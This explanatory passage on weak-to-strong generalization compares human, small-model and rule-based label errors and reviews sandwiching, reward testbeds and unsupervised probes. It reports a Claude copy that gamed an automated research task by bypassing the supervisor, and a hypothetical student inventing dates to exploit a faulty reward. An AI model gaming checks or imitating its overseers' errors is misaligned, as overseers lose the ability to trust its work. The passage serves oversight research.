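| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
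| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1% | 62.5% | 70.2% |

On detecting personal attacks, REALM closed about two-thirds of the gap between naive finetuning and finetuning on correct labels. Half of the annotators were barely better than chance. If they supplied half of the labels and the other annotators were almost always right, about 75% of the labels were correct, and naive finetuning was already much more accurate than that. Taking a majority vote over several labels per comment barely improved naive finetuning, whereas REALM reached 93.5% with all the labels.

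The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, so knowing which raters to trust didn't help, and the method had almost no effect. The student still scored 8 points below what it could reach with correct labels. Some of that gap could come from errors the raters share, but emotions are also ambiguous, and some labels may be a matter of opinion.

If most annotators share a misconception, the method could discount an annotator who is right. Suppose 30% of questions have feature F, most annotators get exactly those questions wrong, and one annotator is always correct. A student that has learned the majority's pattern agrees with the majority every time and with the correct annotator 70% of the time. With two possible answers, 70% agreement corresponds to a reliability of 0.4, so training would give less weight to the only annotator who is right about F.

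The researchers also simulated annotators whose mistakes depended only on the annotator and the right answer, with no randomness. On riddles with five options, REALM improved their largest student by 10.5 points, about as much as it did with random mistakes. But each simulated annotator had a different pattern of error, so this too tests individual mistakes. The students had at most 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also gives each person a single reliability value for a whole task, so it can't represent someone who is reliable on most questions but wrong about one topic.

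### Comparing sources of error

No published study seems to compare labels from people, a small model and a corruption rule at the same accuracy. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) come closest in *NoiseBench*. Their task is to find the names in news sentences and classify each as a person, place, organization or something else. They assembled several sets of real labels for the same 5,885 sentences. For each set, they made a simulated one that confused the same categories about as often, but with the errors placed at random.

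The researchers finetuned the same language model on each set and measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed names and false ones. With correct labels, the model scored 94.0. These figures allow only a rough estimate of PGR, because the labels were scored on the training sentences and the model on the test sentences.

| Source of labels | Labels' F1 | Student's F1 | Rough PGR | Rough PGR with simulated errors |
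|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 63.4 | 70.5 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Crowd workers, correct label used if anyone gave it | 84.7 | 86.7 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Look-up in databases of names | 68.7 | 70.8 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Rules and other automatic labelers | 59.6 | 65.9 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 62.6 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The student did better than its labels in every row, whether they came from human or automatic supervisors. But it recovered much less of the gap when the labels had real human errors than when the errors were simulated. Expert labels, which aren't in the table, had an F1 of 94.5. The student trained on them scored only 89.8, compared with 93.7 for a student trained on a similar number of simulated errors.

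Merdjanovska and colleagues also found more direct evidence of copying when they tested the student on names that had been mislabeled in training. After training on real labels, the student did poorly on those names, whatever the source of the labels. With simulated errors at the lowest rates, it did nearly as well on them as on names that had been labeled correctly. The student also memorized real errors almost immediately, but simulated ones only later in training. The real errors were more plausible. One marked "Swiss" as a place, while a simulated error marked "cycling" as a name.

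This is the clearest case here of a model repeating human mistakes, and it supports the suspicion that randomly placed errors make the problem look too easy. It doesn't show that human errors are easier to copy than a language model's. The rough PGR is almost the same for crowd workers and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's labels lost more compared with their simulated version (6.0 points of F1, against 1.8 for the crowd's majority vote). However, the sources differed in both how often they erred and how. Crowd workers mostly missed names, while GPT-3.5 often marked words that weren't names. The student was also much less capable than GPT-3.5, so in that part of the experiment a stronger model supervised a weaker one.

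GPT-3.5's labels no longer represent well what language models produce. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports F1 scores of 75.1 to 85.0 for newer models' labels on the same data, and the mix of errors depends heavily on the prompt. The best of these labels are about as accurate as the better set of crowd labels, so the two could now be compared at equal accuracy on this task.

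## How to judge a stand-in for human supervisors

Equal accuracy is only one condition for a fair comparison between people, small models and corruption rules. Researchers want a training method that works with a stand-in to also work when people supervise a much stronger model, and whether it does depends on several other properties of the stand-in.

### What makes a good stand-in

Most importantly, the stand-in's errors should be about as easy for the student to imitate as human errors will be for a future model. Even an experiment with human labels might be too optimistic, because a future model will probably know more about how people go wrong than current models do. Errors that are partly unpredictable for a student today could be predictable for that model, and so easier to imitate.

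A stand-in's errors should also fall mainly on hard questions, since people supervising advanced systems will presumably still get easy ones right. Suppose a supervisor labels 60 easy and 40 hard questions and gets 30 wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 30% of the labels are wrong on both kinds of question, but if they all fall on the hard questions, 75% of the labels there are wrong. A student that can tell hard questions from easy ones then fits the labels better by giving false answers to the hard ones.

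Stand-ins being compared need the same error rate, or a difference in results could come from the number of errors instead of the kind. Nobody knows how often people will be wrong on future tasks, so it makes sense to test several rates. On yes-or-no questions, it also helps to match the split between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, because the judges in the timed RLHF study shifted toward approval.

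Scoring the student requires correct labels from a source more reliable than a vote among similar people, because a misconception they share would be counted as correct. Li and Cai proved that unlabeled data isn't always enough to tell which supervisor has the better student, so it can't replace these labels.

The student must also be capable of doing much better than its supervisor, because a small gap makes the performance gap recovered (PGR) imprecise. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. This alone makes PGR uncertain by about 0.06 if the ceiling is 20 points above the supervisor, and by about 0.3 if it is only 4 points above.

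Finally, researchers must be able to afford many attempts. In Anthropic's automated research project, the nine copies of Claude spent 800 hours and about $18,000 improving the PGR for one pair of small models. Collecting new human labels for every attempt would be impractical, but researchers can reuse one set. At $20 an hour and three minutes per label, 10,000 labels cost $10,000. Methods might become tuned to that set, so researchers should keep a second set, from different people, for the final test.

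Experiments that are easy to repeat also produce methods that ignore the supervisor. One copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry. A method like this would score equally well with any supervisor, so its success would not be evidence about learning from people.

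| Criterion | Small model | Corruption rule | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors as imitable as human errors will be | Doubtful: a student has little reason to know them in advance | Adjustable, but simple rules are easy for reasons unrelated to human text | Closest, though a future model may predict them better |
| Errors on hard questions | Partly: questions that are hard for a small model may be easy for people | Only if the rule targets hard questions | Mostly, plus careless slips on easy ones |
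| Matched error rate | Approximately, by changing the model's size or training | Exactly | With difficulty, by choosing labelers or setting time limits |
| Correct labels for scoring | Yes, on any task with an answer key | Yes, because the rule starts from them | Often missing, because many datasets treat people's votes as correct |
| Real capability gap | Large and adjustable | Artificial: unflipped labels come straight from the answer key | Yes, where the model outperforms non-experts |
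| Affordable repetition | Cheap | Almost free | Expensive to collect, cheap to reuse |

### Children as supervisors

Burns and colleagues proposed having third-graders, who are about eight years old, supervise the strongest models, to check that results with human supervisors are qualitatively similar to those with small models. Even if the PGRs differed, researchers could develop methods on small models and trust the ranking as long as both kinds of supervisor put the methods in the same order. But if the confidence loss beat naive finetuning by a wide margin with small-model labels and made no difference with children's labels, the small model would be a poor stand-in for human supervisors.

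Children would mostly guess on college-level science questions, and random errors are the easiest kind for a student model to filter out. Simple arithmetic word problems would work better, because children know enough to make characteristic mistakes, such as adding two numbers whenever they see the word "more". A language model's training data may include descriptions of these mistakes in teaching materials, although it probably contains far more about how adults think.

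Children differ from the supervisors of a superhuman model because they lack knowledge that adults have already written down, while those supervisors would lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with children as the weak supervisors, perhaps because collecting thousands of labels from them would be slow. Adults without specialist training are a more practical choice.

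### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, proposed an experiment in 2021 called sandwiching. It has that name because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do a task reliably without help from the experts, who judge the result at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the non-experts' method and start again. They want a method that succeeds on the first attempt, because nobody could correct the non-experts if the model were better than every expert.

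The researchers' own experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with an AI assistant but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY dataset.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
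| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The two groups began with five people each, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring well above the model when working alone (84% and 89%). Excluding them preserved the capability gap but made it harder to notice people whom the model didn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but real supervisors of very hard tasks would not see it.

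The method also suits open-ended work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who can't fully specify or check the software they want. A model writes a requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the result.

To study copying, researchers would also train a student on the non-experts' labels and score it against the experts' answers. It would then matter whether the non-experts had consulted the model. Bowman and colleagues' participants sometimes accepted its false claims because they sounded plausible. Their weighted vote on exam questions was right only 81% of the time, even at the highest possible confidence. If the student itself had made those false claims, it could presumably predict the resulting errors very well. Assistance could therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones easier to copy.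 Comparing assisted and unassisted labels at equal accuracy would test this.

### Rewards with known errors

Anthropic's 2025 research recommendations propose testbeds in which the student knows about the supervisor's errors from the start. As before, $R^*$ is the correct reward and $R$ is the faulty one used in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add systematic errors to $R^*$ to produce $R$.
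2. Make sure the student understands the errors, for example by explaining some of them in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives).
3. Train the student on $R$, possibly with some protection, such as training only on cases where $R$ is very likely to be right.
4. Score the student with $R^*$.

For example, $R^*$ might reward correct answers to history questions, while $R$ also rewards wrong answers that give an exact date. The system prompt would include a note that exact dates impress the graders. A student that learned to invent dates would score high on $R$ and low on $R^*$.

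Researchers could run this experiment with and without the explanation, keeping the student and the reward rule the same so that only the student's prior knowledge of the errors changes. The difference in final accuracy would then come close to measuring the effect of imitation saliency directly. Comparing two supervisors isolates this effect less well, because their errors also differ in other ways.

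The student also learns from the explanation that the rewards are mistaken, which might encourage it to avoid them. A third version could describe what the graders reward without calling it an error. Knowledge from a prompt may also work differently from knowledge from pretraining, so it would be more realistic to train the student beforehand on documents that describe the graders' habits. Either version is less extreme than putting the weak label itself in the prompt, because the student still has to work out where the errors occur.

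### A model of human error

A model trained to reproduce human errors could combine some of the advantages of people and small models. Researchers would collect human labels on questions with known answers, train the model to predict those labels, and compare its predictions with labels from people left out of the training data. They should compare both which questions it gets wrong and how many. The model could then label as many new questions as the student's training requires.

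The way researchers draw labels from the simulator affects how easily a student can copy its errors. Suppose the simulator gives a 70% chance that a person will wrongly approve an answer. If it always outputs the more likely label, it approves every such answer. Its errors are then more regular than people's, which could make copying look too easy. If it instead approves 70% of these answers at random, its errors are realistically frequent, but any pattern in human behavior that it missed becomes noise. A stronger student might have found that pattern in real labels, so this method could make copying look too hard.

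Chess would be a convenient test. The Maia networks imitate players of a given strength, and engines can identify the best moves. Researchers could train one strong student on Maia's moves and another on the moves of a weakened engine that plays equally well but less like a person, then compare the two. Real players' moves would provide a third set of labels with little extra work.

### A worked experiment

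Suppose researchers have 8,000 hard science questions, each with a proposed answer, and a supervisor must judge whether each answer is correct. Half of the answers are correct, and experts have determined which ones. The researchers reserve 2,000 questions for testing and use the other 6,000 for training.

Non-experts label all 8,000 questions, which costs $8,000 at the pay and speed assumed above. Suppose they wrongly approve 30% of the incorrect answers and wrongly reject 20% of the correct ones, so they are right 75% of the time. The researchers then make two more label sets with the same two error rates. For one, they finetune a small model on separate questions, choose a version with about the right accuracy, and adjust its approval cut-off to match those rates. For the other, they use a rule that approves the longest 30% of the incorrect answers and rejects the shortest 20% of the correct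 ones.

They finetune copies of one strong model on each label set, with several repetitions, and another copy on correct labels. Each supervisor is wrong on 500 of the test questions. The researchers look only at those 500 and count how often the student gives the same wrong answer. They then subtract how often the copy trained on correct labels does so, since some questions are simply hard. With invented numbers, the results might be:

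| Supervisor | Errors the student repeats | Errors the correctly trained copy also makes | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Non-experts | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Length rule | 90% | 15% | 75 points |

Each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between 18 and 32.

These results alone would not show whether the student copied people more because it could predict them better, so the researchers test prediction separately. They show a fresh copy of the student a question and a proposed answer, tell it whether the answer is correct, and ask how likely the supervisor is to misjudge that answer. Without knowing whether the answer is correct, a student that was merely good at science would seem good at predicting any fairly accurate supervisor.

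To score these estimates, the researchers pair a question the supervisor got wrong with one it got right. The proposed answers in each pair are either both correct or both incorrect. The student succeeds if it gave the first question a higher chance of supervisor error. A student that knows nothing about the supervisor would succeed on half of the pairs. The researchers run the test with only a description of the supervisor, such as "a person without scientific training", and again after showing the student 20, 200 and 2,000 of the supervisor's training labels.

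The early scores are the best measure of imitation saliency, because saliency concerns what the student has before training. If a supervisor's errors become predictable only after 2,000 examples, they are systematic but not very salient. A poor score with no examples is harder to interpret, because a model may have useful knowledge that it doesn't use when asked directly. The score after 20 examples would help show whether the model had such unused knowledge.

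If the student can predict people's errors early and also repeats more of them, small-model experiments are probably too optimistic on this task. If it predicts people's errors better but doesn't repeat more of them, the truth was easier to learn from 6,000 labels, and a larger training set would show whether it stays easier. Testing students of several sizes would show whether stronger models are better at predicting human errors, as the original argument assumes.

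### Training without flawed labels

Another option is to keep unreliable labels out of training. One way to do this is easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a model on questions people can answer correctly and relies on it to apply what it learns to harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) contrasts this with weak-to-strong generalization, where labels for the hard tasks may exist but are unreliable. Anthropic thinks easy-to-hard generalization could be especially useful when people's labels on hard tasks contain systematic errors.

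Burns and colleagues tested whether models trained only on easy problems do well on harder ones. One test used chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well human players solve them. The models trained only on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. They often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on those above 2000 they did about as well as without finetuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy questions often did well, but including harder questions with correct labels generally improved accuracy.

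Correct labels on easy questions don't teach a student to repeat mistakes, but they don't rule out the human simulator either, as in the vault example. The simulator would differ from an honest student only on the hard questions, which have no labels.

Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct labels and looks for answers that make sense together according to the model's own representations. One method trains a linear probe to give confident, opposite scores to a claim followed by "yes" and the same claim followed by "no". A probe that detects truth would do this, but so could a probe that detects some other feature, such as whether a statement is left-wing.

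Canavan and colleagues tested both approaches on data with features that competed with the truth. Most methods became less accurate with the flattery cue described earlier, in which a professor agrees with one of two answers to a math problem. The methods included a probe trained on correct labels for the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

In the earlier result on political statements, all methods except ensembles of one kind of probe followed political leaning instead of the truth, even though the two were uncorrelated in the data. A test on comments from a news site gave a similar result. When asked whether comments were sexually explicit, every method except one based on repeated prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

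Two kinds of unsupervised probe also did significantly worse when all the math solutions in their training data were correct, though not when all were incorrect. In another test, the researchers mixed math solutions with political claims with no objectively correct answer. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, but all of them were about as confident on the political claims as on the math. Combining unsupervised training with easy labeled questions or combining many probes sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across the tests.

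The researchers acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic. They list human beliefs as a feature that might be more salient than truth, but none of their datasets directly tested popular misconceptions. The 2,000 test questions in the worked experiment could test these. A student trained only on easy questions, or without labels, would never have seen the non-experts' answers. If it still repeated more of their errors than the copy trained on correct labels did, flawed human labels could not be the cause. The student might instead be following human beliefs it had learned in pretraining.
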